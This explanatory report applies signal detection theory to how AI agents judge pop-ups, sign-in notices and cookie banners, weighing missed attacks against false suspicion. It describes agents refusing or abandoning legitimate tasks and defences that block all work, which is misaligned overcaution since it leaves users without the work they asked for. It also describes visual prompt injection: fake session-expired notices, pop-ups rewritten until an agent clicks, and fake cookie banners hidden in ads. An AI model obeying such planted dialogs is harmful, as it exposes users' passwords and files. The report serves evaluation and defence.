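# Missed attacks and false suspicion when AI agents judge pop-ups, dialogs and other interface cues

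## The decision an agent faces when a dialog appears

Some AI models now act as agents, operating computers and web browsers on a user's behalf. As they work, they encounter pop-ups, cookie banners, sign-in notices and permission dialogs that call for a response. This report calls these "interface events". Most serve an ordinary purpose and come from the site or the operating system, but attackers plant others to get the agent to reveal a password, run a program or open a page it shouldn't. An agent can err by acting on a hostile event or by rejecting a legitimate one, and a change that reduces one error often increases the other.

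Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest television on a shop's site. The agent sorts the televisions by price, and on the third page of results a box appears with the words "Your session has expired. Sign in again." Shops do log out idle visitors, so the notice may be real. It could also be an advertisement that uses the same words to look like a notice, with a button leading to a copy of the shop's sign-in page.

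### What the agent sees

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer from screenshots by clicking and typing. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The model requests an action, such as a screenshot or a click at a given pixel, and the developer's software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model answers in text. The agent receives both the expired-session notice and the web address at the top of the window as pixels, and it specifies a click as a pair of coordinates. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click can log a user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what lies under it.

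A browser-use agent works only on web pages, and it gets a list of the page's elements along with the screenshot. In the format of Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the notice might appear as a line for a button labelled "Sign in" with a reference number, which the agent can use to click the button. The agent also receives each tab's title and address as text. OpenAI divides its developer tools the same way, with one set for screenshots, mouse and keyboard and another for page text, controls and tabs.

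In the television case, the list lets the agent read the tab's address as text instead of from the screenshot, but this helps less than it seems to. Whoever writes a page element also writes its label, and content embedded from another site, including many advertisements, often has no useful entry in the list. Anthropic notes that the agent then works from the screenshot, and a planted notice is quite likely to appear in this embedded content.

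The two kinds of agent also differ in how much damage a wrong click can do. A computer-use agent with full access can read files and run commands on the user's machine. A browser-use agent stays inside the browser, though it may be logged in to the user's email or file storage.

### Visual prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the user's instructions and the material it encounters while working as one continuous input. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to this lack of separation, since untrusted text can imitate trusted text and the model has no firm way to rank them. In visual prompt injection, an attacker places hostile content on a page or screen to make an agent do something its user did not ask for.

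*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can target an agent without breaking into the shop, by using space they legitimately control, such as a seller's own product page or an email to the user. The benchmark has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The Amazon task resembles the television example. The user wants glasses at the lowest price, and a pop-up on the product page asks the agent to do something else, such as filling in a form using a file from the user's computer.

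OpenAI advises developers that text on a screen cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions. That rule is enough for an agent to reject the pop-up's request for a private file. It is much less helpful for the expired-session notice, which contains an instruction but also reports a fact about the site. An agent that could never act on such reports could not shop at all. Wang and colleagues call tasks "context-dependent" when the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way, and they judge that 34 of the 41 published defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks.

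Foerster and colleagues built an agent whose planner writes the complete plan before it sees anything on the screen, so no page can add an instruction. The plan still needs branches such as "if a cookie banner is visible, deal with it", because real sites have cookie banners. The researchers hid fake cookie pop-ups inside advertising banners, and these could send the agent to an attacker's site along a branch its own planner had written. The agent therefore still had to judge whether a banner was what it appeared to be, even though the page could not change its plan.

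The session notice is also a good disguise because real sites often make users renew an expired session before they can continue. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites a pop-up's text until an agent clicks on it. When the agent overlooks the pop-up, the system recasts the message as a false prerequisite, something the agent must resolve before it can continue the user's task. A fake session notice fits this pattern. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes expiring sessions and pauses for sign-in as part of the normal operation of a browser that an agent runs remotely, so the agent cannot treat such notices as suspicious just because they appear. Even closely related models can disagree about one. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), one Claude model ignored a pop-up as malicious, while another clicked "Authorize" on the same pop-up.

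### Four outcomes

The notice is either planted or genuine, and the agent either treats it as hostile or does not.

| | Agent treats the notice as hostile | Agent treats the notice as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted notice** | Hit: the password stays safe | Missed attack: the agent follows the link to the false sign-in page |
| **Genuine notice** | False suspicion: the agent turns away a request it needed to meet | Correct acceptance: the agent signs in again, or has the user do so, and continues |

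The attack is the signal, and treating an event as hostile is the positive response, in the sense that a medical test is positive when it detects disease. The hit rate is the share of hostile events that the agent treats as hostile, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate events that it treats as hostile. Because the two rates have different denominators, measuring both requires testing the agent on planted and genuine notices.

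Behaviour does not always fit neatly into the table. An agent may carry on reading television prices because it recognised the notice as fake or because it did not register the notice at all. The password is safe in both cases, but only the first involves judgement. Lu and colleagues separate the two. They count a click on the pop-up's target button as a successful attack and a click on the close button as a rejection. For any other response, they use a language model to classify the agent's written reasoning as either identifying and rejecting the pop-up or failing to engage with it. Cao and colleagues make a similar distinction among agents that never attempted the planted task. Counting an oversight as a hit overstates the agent's ability to detect attacks, since the same inattention would make it overlook a genuine notice.

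### The forms suspicion takes

"Treats as hostile" covers several quite different actions, and their costs differ a lot when the notice turns out to be genuine.

The agent can dismiss the box by clicking its close button. If the shop shows its prices to everyone, a mistaken dismissal does almost no harm. If some prices are for members only, the agent may report the wrong television as the cheapest. Dismissal may also be unsafe when the notice is fake, because the attacker drew the close button. Lu and colleagues count a click on the close button as a successful rejection, while *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents to be both capable and safe, counts any click inside the planted dialog as a forbidden event.

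Refusing is a little different because the agent leaves the box alone, ignores its instructions and looks for another way forward. It could type the shop's address into the address bar and sign in from the front page. *Beyond Task Completion* prescribes that route for another of its hazards. For the session notice, it works whether the notice is real or planted, but it takes a few extra steps and may lose the agent's place in the search results.

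Abandoning the task is much worse for the user, who gets no television prices at all. It also makes the agent easy to obstruct, because a fake notice can stop it even if the agent recognises the notice as fake. Wang and colleagues found eight defences that reject the whole run when they detect an injection. They found no defence that protects availability, the agent's ability to keep working while under attack.

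A filter can also remove suspicious content before the model reads it. In the television case, the agent would then never learn that the session had expired, and might keep clicking through a site that no longer responds as expected. Dismissals and refusals appear in the agent's record of its actions, but when a filter silently removes a genuine notice, neither the agent nor the user has any reason to suspect a mistake, and the failure may look like incompetence on the agent's part.

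The last option is to stop and ask the user. Anthropic uses classifiers, small models that sort content into categories, to scan what the agent's tools return. When they flag a possible injection, they steer the agent to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Anthropic concedes that this does not suit every use, such as runs with no human in the loop. A question delays the work by a few seconds if the user is at the desk, but until morning if the user left the agent working overnight.

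Some pause is hard to avoid at sign-in. OpenAI advises developers to keep users in control of data transmission, and counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission. By that standard, a planted sign-in notice does its harm once the password is typed, even if nobody presses the button. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user enters the password through a form whose contents the model cannot see. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a separate review model checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing before the user does this. The review model and then the user must still decide whether the notice is genuine, and either can miss an attack or distrust a genuine notice.

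### Why counting successful attacks is not enough

Two hypothetical agents each meet 100 planted notices and 100 genuine ones. The first rejects 95 of the planted notices and 4 of the genuine ones. The second rejects all 200. If they are scored only on how many attacks succeed, the second agent does better, with none against a possible five. However, it cannot get past any genuine sign-in notice, and its results on the planted notices alone would not show whether it can tell the two kinds apart.

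Wang and colleagues tested defences for agents that call software tools through text, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. One defence, Progent, had the lowest attack success rate against injections that try to switch the agent to a different tool. But with no attack present, its usefulness score fell below 0.3, which the researchers attributed to blanket refusal. Because refusing early saves work, it took only about 79% as long as the undefended agent, so it would look excellent if judged only on security and speed.

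The compromise rate is the share of attack runs in which the agent completes the attacker's aim, so it can also be low because the agent falls for attacks but lacks the skill to complete them. When Cao and colleagues tested UI-TARS, a small model trained for operating screens, it attempted the planted task in 79% of the Amazon cases but completed none, giving it a compromise rate of zero there. It had failed to recognise most of the attacks, and a more competent model with the same judgement would have carried them out.

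Requiring the agent to finish the user's task closes part of the gap. In *Beyond Task Completion*, an agent passes a pop-up test safely only if it ignores the planted dialog and completes the original task, so an agent that refuses everything fails. But the planted dialog is an overlay that leaves the underlying application unchanged, so ignoring it is always right. An agent that ignored every dialog would do well on these tests, then get stuck when a shop had really logged it out. To expose that habit, a test has to include genuine notices that the agent must act on, ideally ones that look much like the planted dialogs. Evaluators can then measure both missed attacks and false suspicion, and use the two rates to separate the agent's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes attacks from genuine notices) from its threshold (how readily it becomes suspicious).

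### What phishing research can contribute

People have faced a similar decision with email for decades. When a message says an account has expired and offers a link, the reader can judge it by its logo, sender's name, tone and web address, but a forger can copy or approximate all of these. The reader can err by trusting a fraudulent message or by deleting a real one, and researchers have measured both errors in experiments that mix the two kinds of message. Phishing research is therefore the closest large body of evidence on how both error rates change when attacks become rare or when people are trained to be more careful.

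The analogy has limits. People get tired and bored over a long day of email, while an agent does not tire in that sense. People also learn on the job, from a colleague's warning or an embarrassing mistake, but an agent doesn't learn from a false notice it saw yesterday unless its developer gives it a memory or retrains it.

The larger difference is that copies of one agent tend to make the same errors. If a thousand employees receive the same fraudulent email, some will fall for it and others will report it, and one report can protect the rest. A thousand copies of an agent share the same weights and are likely to read the same notice in much the same way. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes a test in which a user asked an agent to run a script from an email, and the script secretly sent the user's passwords and keys to an attacker. One Claude model stayed safe in all three runs and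 another was unsafe in all three. Three runs are few, and agents do vary from run to run, but this pattern changes what an average miss rate means. A 5% miss rate among employees suggests that a few people fall for most fraudulent emails. The same rate for an agent could come from a handful of notices that fool almost every copy, and an attacker who finds one of those can use it on every customer. False suspicion spreads in the same way. If the agent mistakes one shop's genuine session notice for an attack, it may do so for everyone who sends it to that shop.

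## Telling attacks apart and being ready to suspect them

An agent that meets the expired-session notice can consider whether the button leads to the shop's own domain, whether the box sits inside an advertising frame, and whether it signed in only two minutes earlier. Often no single clue settles whether the notice is genuine. Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence. It grew out of perception experiments in which listeners reported whether they had heard a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later uses in lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

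### Two kinds of notice on one scale

The theory assumes that the observer, whether a person or an agent, combines its clues into a single quantity, here the strength of the evidence that an interface event is hostile. Planted notices produce stronger evidence on average than genuine ones, but both vary. A fake with a misspelled shop name gives strong evidence, while a careful copy may give hardly any. A genuine notice can also look suspicious, for instance when a shop sends customers to an unfamiliar domain to sign in. A graph of how often each strength of evidence occurs would show two overlapping humps, with the planted notices to the right of the genuine ones.

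The observer treats an event as hostile whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of the planted hump above the threshold, and the false alarm rate F is the share of the genuine hump above it. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). With the threshold half a standard deviation above the lower centre, H is 93% and F is 31%. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation would cut F to 7%, but H would fall to 69%. An observer can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time only if the humps overlap less, which requires better evidence or better use of it.

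*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes errors as real perceptions that happen to differ from reality. On this view, the planted notice that got through did look genuine enough to the agent, which need not have been guessing. In people, perceptions vary partly because of noise in the nervous system, so the same stimulus can feel different on two occasions. For an agent, more of the variation probably comes from differences between the notices. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the agent and the particular set of notices. When Lu and colleagues' system rewrites a pop-up until an agent clicks on it, it moves the planted hump to the left, which lowers the agent's sensitivity although the agent has not changed.

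### From two rates to d′ and c

The theory uses distances rather than shares, so the function z converts H and F. For a given share, z gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, with that share of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, because half the area is to the left of the centre, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, this function is NORM.S.INV.

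Suppose an agent treats 84% of planted notices and 16% of genuine ones as hostile. For 84% of the planted hump to lie above the threshold, the centre of that hump must be one standard deviation above it. By the same reasoning, the centre of the genuine hump is one standard deviation below it, so the centres are two apart. This distance is the sensitivity d′, pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

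At a d′ of 0 the agent cannot tell the two kinds apart at all. The threshold c is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the place where the observer draws the line:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the agent misses attacks at the same rate as it raises false alarms. A negative c means that it needs less evidence to suspect an attack, and a positive c means that it is more trusting. Psychologists call a negative c "liberal" because the observer answers yes freely. The term is confusing here because a liberal agent is more suspicious.

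Two hypothetical agents have quite different error rates but the same d′.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks treated as hostile (H) | 80% | 95% |
| Legitimate dialogs treated as hostile (F) | 20% | 48.5% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Threshold c | 0 | −0.80 |

Agent B misses 5 in 100 attacks and Agent A misses 20, but B achieves this by rejecting almost half of all legitimate dialogs. A could match B by becoming more suspicious, without getting any better at recognising attacks. A test made up only of attacks does not measure false alarms, so it makes B look four times as safe. An agent that caught 95% of attacks at A's false alarm rate of 20% would be a real improvement, with a d′ of 2.49.

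Overall accuracy doesn't separate the ability to tell attacks apart from the readiness to suspect them. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate dialogs, A is right 80% of the time and B about 73%. B looks like the worse judge, but only its threshold for suspecting an attack is different. Wixted warns against this mistake with the example of two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test, although both have a d′ of about 2.

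### Perfect scores and easy tests

The formulas can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to the count and one case to the total, so H becomes (hits + 0.5) / (attacks + 1), and F is corrected the same way. The agent from the previous section rejected all 100 planted notices and all 100 genuine ones, so both of its corrected rates are 0.995. This gives a d′ of 0, which reflects its failure to tell the two kinds of notice apart, and a c of −2.58, which reflects its readiness to suspect everything.

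After this correction, the d′ of an agent that makes no mistakes depends on the size of the test. It is 3.96 with 20 attacks and 20 legitimate dialogs, and 5.87 with 300 of each. Comparing two near-perfect agents is therefore fair only if they faced the same number of cases. With three or four runs per case, even a perfect record is weak evidence.

The legitimate items in a test can also be too easy. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses why people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes. Their sensitivity may have dropped, in which case false alarms should rise, or they may have become less willing to report a signal, in which case false alarms should fall. If there were almost no false alarms at the start, they can hardly fall further, and the two explanations become hard to separate. An agent benchmark whose legitimate dialogs are all plainly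 harmless has the same weakness. If hits rise or fall after a change to the agent, it is hard to tell whether the agent's sensitivity changed or its willingness to report an attack did.

### The ROC curve

One pair of rates describes an agent at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots H against F for every threshold the agent could use. It starts at the corner where the agent suspects nothing and ends at the corner where it suspects everything. Agents A and B are two points on the same curve, and these are some of the others:

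| Threshold c | Legitimate dialogs treated as hostile | Attacks treated as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| +1.48 | 1% | 26% |
| +0.80 | 5% | 51.5% |
| 0 (Agent A) | 20% | 80% |
| −0.80 (Agent B) | 48.5% | 95% |
| −1.48 | 74% | 99% |

Users who meet dozens of dialogs a day might tolerate the first row's false alarm rate of one in a hundred, but at this sensitivity the agent would miss about three attacks in four. With a d′ of 3.4, it would catch 86% of them at the same false alarm rate. Which row is best depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does.

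The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises sensitivity across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gives the agent more evidence of hostility than a randomly chosen legitimate dialog. An AUC of 0.5 means the agent is guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. A and B both have an AUC of 0.88. An evaluator needs graded answers to trace the curve. If an agent rates its suspicion from 1 to 6, each of the five boundaries between neighbouring ratings serves as a threshold, so one test yields five points on the curve.

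### When one kind varies more than the other

Both formulas assume that the two humps are equally wide. Planted notices may well vary more than genuine ones, since some attackers are careless and others copy a site exactly. Suppose the genuine notices have a standard deviation of 1 and the planted ones, centred two units higher, have a standard deviation of 2. If the agent is trusting and its threshold is at the centre of the planted hump, H is 50% and F is 2.3%, so d′ is 2.0. If it is more suspicious and the threshold is one unit lower, the rates are 69% and 16%, and d′ is 1.5. Another unit lower, they are 84% and 50%, and d′ is 1.0. Only the threshold has changed, yet d′ has halved. Someone who tested the agent before and after adding a warning to its instructions could easily conclude that the warning had damaged its judgement, when it had only made the agent more suspicious.

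With several points on the ROC curve, an evaluator can check for this. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), the points form a straight line, and its slope s is the spread of the legitimate dialogs divided by the spread of the attacks. A slope of 1 means equal spreads, and in this example the slope is 0.5. A corrected measure then replaces d′:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

It gives 1.26 at all three thresholds. The slope can't be estimated from a single pair of rates, so the conclusion that A and B discriminate equally well depends on an assumption about it. If s were 0.5 for both, d_a would be 1.6 for A and 2.1 for B, and B really would be the better judge. An attack-only test could not have established that B was better either, but the dependence on slope is a reason to treat small differences in d′ with caution when the thresholds are far apart.

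### Refusals under different instructions

Anyone can calculate d′ and c from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, but they are useful for language models only if a developer can, in practice, change a model's readiness to suspect attacks (c) without changing its ability to tell attacks from harmless cues (d′), or the reverse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on harmful and harmless typed requests. The signal was a harmful request and the positive response a refusal, so a low c again means a wary model. They gave 13 models a range of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that prioritized direct answers. All 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts.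 In a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

More detailed instructions, with a rule for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 on average while d′ stayed near 2.4. The kind of instruction had some effect on d′, with averages between 2.25 and 2.46, but the choice of model had a much larger effect. If dialogs work the same way, a developer who adds "be careful of suspicious pop-ups" to an agent's instructions should expect both more hits and more false alarms.

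The evidence is thinner for the newest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests for each prompt, while ten open models answered 850. A small Llama model labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample of 105 responses from the three newest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted a clarifying question as a non-refusal, although stopping to ask the user is one of the main ways an agent can act on suspicion.

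### FLIPACT

Gupta and Tanwisuth's c depends on the requests they used. If the harmless requests had looked more harmful, the midpoint between the two distributions would have moved, and the same model would have had a different c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FLIPACT to avoid this problem. It calculates the strength of the evidence by a rule, so that every model is measured on the same scale with the same zero.

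Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state of the situation is a whole number v, with 0 as the goal: a very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. A tool moves the state in a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, by a number of steps μ from one to three. The evidence score is how much closer to the goal the tool leaves things:

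ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is Yes when the score is above 0. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings the very dry room from −2 to 0 and scores +2. It worsens the dangerously wet room, from 3 to 5, and scores −2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one.

These four questions form a 2×2 set in which each of two tools appears once with the state it fixes and once with the state it worsens. All four require knowing what each tool does and what each room needs, so a model that treats humidifiers as good regardless of the room gets one of the two humidifier questions wrong. The main test has 1,880 questions, of which 840 belong to a complete set of four. Two language models annotated what each tool does, but the rule computed every answer. A simple classifier given only the wording did no better than chance.

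Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model, relating its share of Yes answers to the evidence score. The steepness of the curve is the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is its criterion, τ. Dong and colleagues call a model with a positive τ conservative because it requires more evidence than the rule does before it approves an action.

FLIPACT's terms are the reverse of those used for dialogs. In FLIPACT the signal is an action worth taking and the positive response is to act, whereas for a pop-up the signal is an attack and the positive response is to hold back. Acting when one should corresponds to accepting a legitimate dialog, and acting when one should not corresponds to missing an attack. Swapping the terms in the formulas leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, so a conservative model in FLIPACT corresponds to a suspicious agent with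 a negative c. The size of τ doesn't translate, because it is measured in steps of evidence, not standard deviations.

With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 21 of the 44 open models tested gave well-determined criteria, and 18 of those 21 were conservative. The typical model approved only about half of the helpful actions. Part of this conservatism is a bias toward answering "No". Dong and colleagues tested for this bias by reversing the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. The bias accounted for most of the apparent conservatism in 4 of 16 models, and the other 12 stayed conservative without it.

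Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, equal in size, had criteria of +2.18 (January 2025) and −1.10 (June). These values come from fitted curves and are more reliable for sign and rank than for exact distance, but the raw answers differ in the same direction. The reported accuracies imply that the January version approved about 44% of warranted actions and 22% of unwarranted ones, while the June version approved 76% and 48%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.6 for the January version and 0.8 for the June version, so the two differ mostly in threshold. They are a real example of the contrast between Agents A and B, and someone who tested only unwarranted actions would have preferred the older version.

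### Moving the threshold from inside the model

Dong and colleagues also tried to shift the criterion directly through steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it answers. The vector points in a direction that separates the model's Yes answers from its No answers. In a separate test of when to call a software tool, steering made all five models more likely to call it. January's Mistral went from calling the tool in 37% of cases to 55%, while its accuracy fell by three percentage points. Further checks did not confirm the effect for two of the five models.

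Distillation makes the change permanent. Dong and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the answers of its own steered copy, after which it no longer needed steering. In four models, the threshold τ moved toward acting, for example from +2.33 to −2.11 in Qwen3-8B and from +2.17 to +0.30 in gemma-3-12b, while sensitivity did not change significantly. The data rule out all but a small change in sensitivity for two of the models but are inconclusive for the other two, including Mistral, whose estimate fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The experiment shows that a developer can move the threshold alone, but Dong and colleagues had chosen steering strengths that left sensitivity roughly intact, so other attempts to move the threshold might reduce sensitivity.

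Nobody in FLIPACT is trying to deceive the model. Nobody kept rewriting the humidifier question until the model got it wrong, and a model that declines to use a humidifier isn't suspicious of it. Even on other tests of when to act, a model's τ is a poor guide to its threshold. Across 18 models, the correlation was close to zero on three of four such tests. So FLIPACT doesn't show how readily an agent will suspect a sign-in notice, and its finding that most models are conservative about tools is no reason to expect most agents to be wary of pop-ups.

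The effects of training on sensitivity and readiness to act seem more likely to carry over. After distillation on physical questions, the models became more ready to act on all six outside tests, including two without Yes or No answers, while their sensitivity held steady. Training on the correct answers raised FLIPACT accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, but the gain in sensitivity did not extend to the outside tests. If agents behave similarly, a developer who trains one to use tools more boldly could also make it more trusting of dialogs, and training it to recognise one kind of fake might not help it recognise another. No one has tested this with dialogs, and it would be worth testing.

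### Temperature

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, changes only the threshold. Three small models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. If temperature changed only the threshold, the AUC should have stayed the same.

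It rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest temperature and the highest in all six combinations of model and question set, and the threshold shifted too. The rise came from higher temperatures pulling the probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart, not from the models becoming more knowledgeable. On one question set, the share of correct answers from the Llama model without assistant training fell from 59% to 34%. In a hearing experiment, the tone stays the same however willing the listener is to report it, but a model at a different temperature may produce a different answer and so have something different to judge. This problem is greater for an agent, because a different click leads to a different screen.

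Cacioli also found that the two distributions had unequal widths in every condition, with correct answers varying more than wrong ones. The slopes ran from about 0.52 to 0.84, compared with roughly 0.80 in studies of human memory, and were lowest in the models trained as assistants. Nobody knows whether attacks likewise vary more than legitimate dialogs in how suspicious they seem to an agent, but slopes this low are a reason to collect graded suspicion ratings where possible rather than rely on d′ from a single pair of rates.

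Cacioli's results on prompts conflict with those of Gupta and Tanwisuth. An instruction to be cautious made the two assistant models refuse 8% to 11% of questions, barely moved the threshold and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The tasks differ, since one concerns a model's confidence in its own answers and the other its refusal of requests, and Cacioli's models are small and old. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a warning in the prompt won't lower sensitivity.

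### Telling a model how common the signal is

An observer should be more ready to suspect an attack where attacks are common. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether language models adjust in this way. Six open models, each tested before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, with AI texts as the signal to detect. The prompt included one sentence giving the share of AI-written texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

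The stated rate moved the threshold. Laubrock made 72 comparisons between a stated 20% and a stated 80%, and in 48 the threshold shifted, always toward answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either rate, so no shift could appear. The average change in c over all 72 was 1.19, larger than the gap between Agents A and B. Sensitivity changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. Threshold and sensitivity can therefore be separated fairly well, though not exactly.

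The models did not adjust by the right amount. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text is AI-written from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, so an ideal observer who believed the statement would multiply its odds by 16 for every text. The raw models multiplied theirs by between 1.2 and 4. After assistant training, five of the six overshot, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000, partly because the training had made their odds more extreme in general. For one Gemma model, the factor fell from about 42,000 to under 300 when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

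Most of these models were poor at telling AI-written texts from human ones. Several ranked them backwards, rating human texts as more likely to be AI-written, including the assistant version of Qwen3-8B, which had a d′ of about −1 on newspaper articles. Stating a rate can make such a model label more texts as AI-written, but it doesn't help the model pick out the right ones. By analogy, telling an agent in its instructions how common fake sign-in notices are could greatly and unpredictably change how many notices it rejects, whether or not it can tell fake notices from real ones.

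Stating the threshold itself may work even less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes tests in which open models were given a threshold for when to answer a question and the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. When the stated threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the threshold the models actually applied rose by only 7 to 31 points in two groups of models and fell in a third. The models followed the rule somewhat better when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. A developer who wants an agent to operate at a particular point on its ROC curve would have to change the wording, measure both error rates and adjust again.

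## Where the threshold should sit: base rates and costs

A short formula gives the best point on the ROC curve from the base rate of attacks and how harmful each kind of error is. For agents, the hard part is finding those numbers.

### Weighing one error against the other

Suppose that an agent has examined the expired-session notice and puts the probability that it is planted at q. If the agent treats the notice as hostile, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the mistake costs C_F, the cost of false suspicion. If it treats the notice as legitimate, it is wrong with probability q, and the mistake costs C_M, the cost of a missed attack. Suspicion is the cheaper choice on average when q·C_M is greater than (1 − q)·C_F, which rearranges to

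q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false suspicion, the agent should treat a notice as hostile once the probability of an attack passes 1%. It should therefore reject many notices that are almost certainly genuine.

Both costs measure how much more a wrong judgment costs than the right one would have. *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk* (Kaivanto, 2014) applies signal detection theory to employees who receive phishing emails. In one example, falling for a fraudulent email costs an employee 20 units, but catching it still costs 0.5, because the employee has to report it and help with the investigation. The cost of a miss, C_M, is therefore 20 − 0.5 = 19.5.

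The probability q mixes the base rate with the evidence in the notice itself, and Bayes' theorem separates them. The odds that a notice is planted, given the evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence occurs with planted notices than with genuine ones. If p is the base rate, the odds beforehand are p/(1 − p), and the agent should suspect the notice when the likelihood ratio exceeds

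β* = [(1 − p)/p] · (C_F/C_M)

When the two humps are equally wide, the likelihood ratio is 1 at the midpoint between their centres and grows by a factor of e^d′ with each standard deviation to the right. It reaches β* at

c* = ln β* / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rare attacks push the threshold up and costly ones pull it down. A tenfold fall in the odds of an attack has exactly the same effect as a tenfold fall in C_M.

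### One attack in a thousand

If an agent has a d′ of 2 and one dialog in 1,000 is hostile, the best it can do depends on the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm.

| Cost of a missed attack ÷ cost of false suspicion | Suspect when the probability exceeds | β* | c* | Attacks caught | Legitimate dialogs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10 | +1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 1 in 37 |
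| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 1 in 190 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | −1.15 | 98% | 56% | 1 in 570 |

In the first row, the agent should let more than half of all attacks through. Catching more of them would mean flagging many more legitimate dialogs, and at this ratio the extra interruptions would do more harm than letting those attacks through.

The table shows the best threshold for each ratio, but even that threshold can perform poorly. If each false suspicion counts as one unit of loss, an agent in the first row that accepted every dialog would lose 100 units per 1,000 dialogs, and the best threshold only cuts this to about 72. In the last row, an agent that rejected every dialog would lose 999 units, and the best threshold cuts this to about 717. The agent's judgement helps most in the middle row, where either accepting or rejecting every dialog would lose about 1,000 units and the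 best threshold cuts this to 317.

Improving sensitivity changes these figures far more than adjusting the threshold could. At a cost ratio of 100, an agent with a d′ of 4 would catch 92% of attacks and flag 0.5% of legitimate dialogs. With a d′ of 1, the best policy would catch fewer than 4% of attacks. An agent that can barely tell attacks from legitimate dialogs should rely mostly on the base rate and the costs, which in this case favour trusting the dialog.

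### What belongs in each cost

The seriousness of a missed attack depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm. A shop can refund an unwanted television, but nobody can recall a private file once an attacker has copied it. A stolen password can expose more than the account it opens, because people reuse passwords and an email account lets an attacker reset the passwords of other accounts. Wang and colleagues also list unauthorised remote use of the user's computer as a consequence of prompt injection. Such access puts at risk whatever the machine can reach. A deployer with many customers should also allow for repeated harm, since a notice that fools one copy of an agent is likely to fool the others.

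False suspicion wastes the user's time, and it can also lose the work the agent had already done. How much is lost depends on what the agent does when it is suspicious. Suppose a planted notice could steal a password, and cleaning up after the theft would take eight hours. If the agent asks a user who is at the desk, a false suspicion might take ten seconds, so the ratio of cleanup time to time lost is 2,880. If the agent responds to the same notice by abandoning an eight-hour overnight run, the ratio is 1, and it should stop only when the notice is more likely planted than not.

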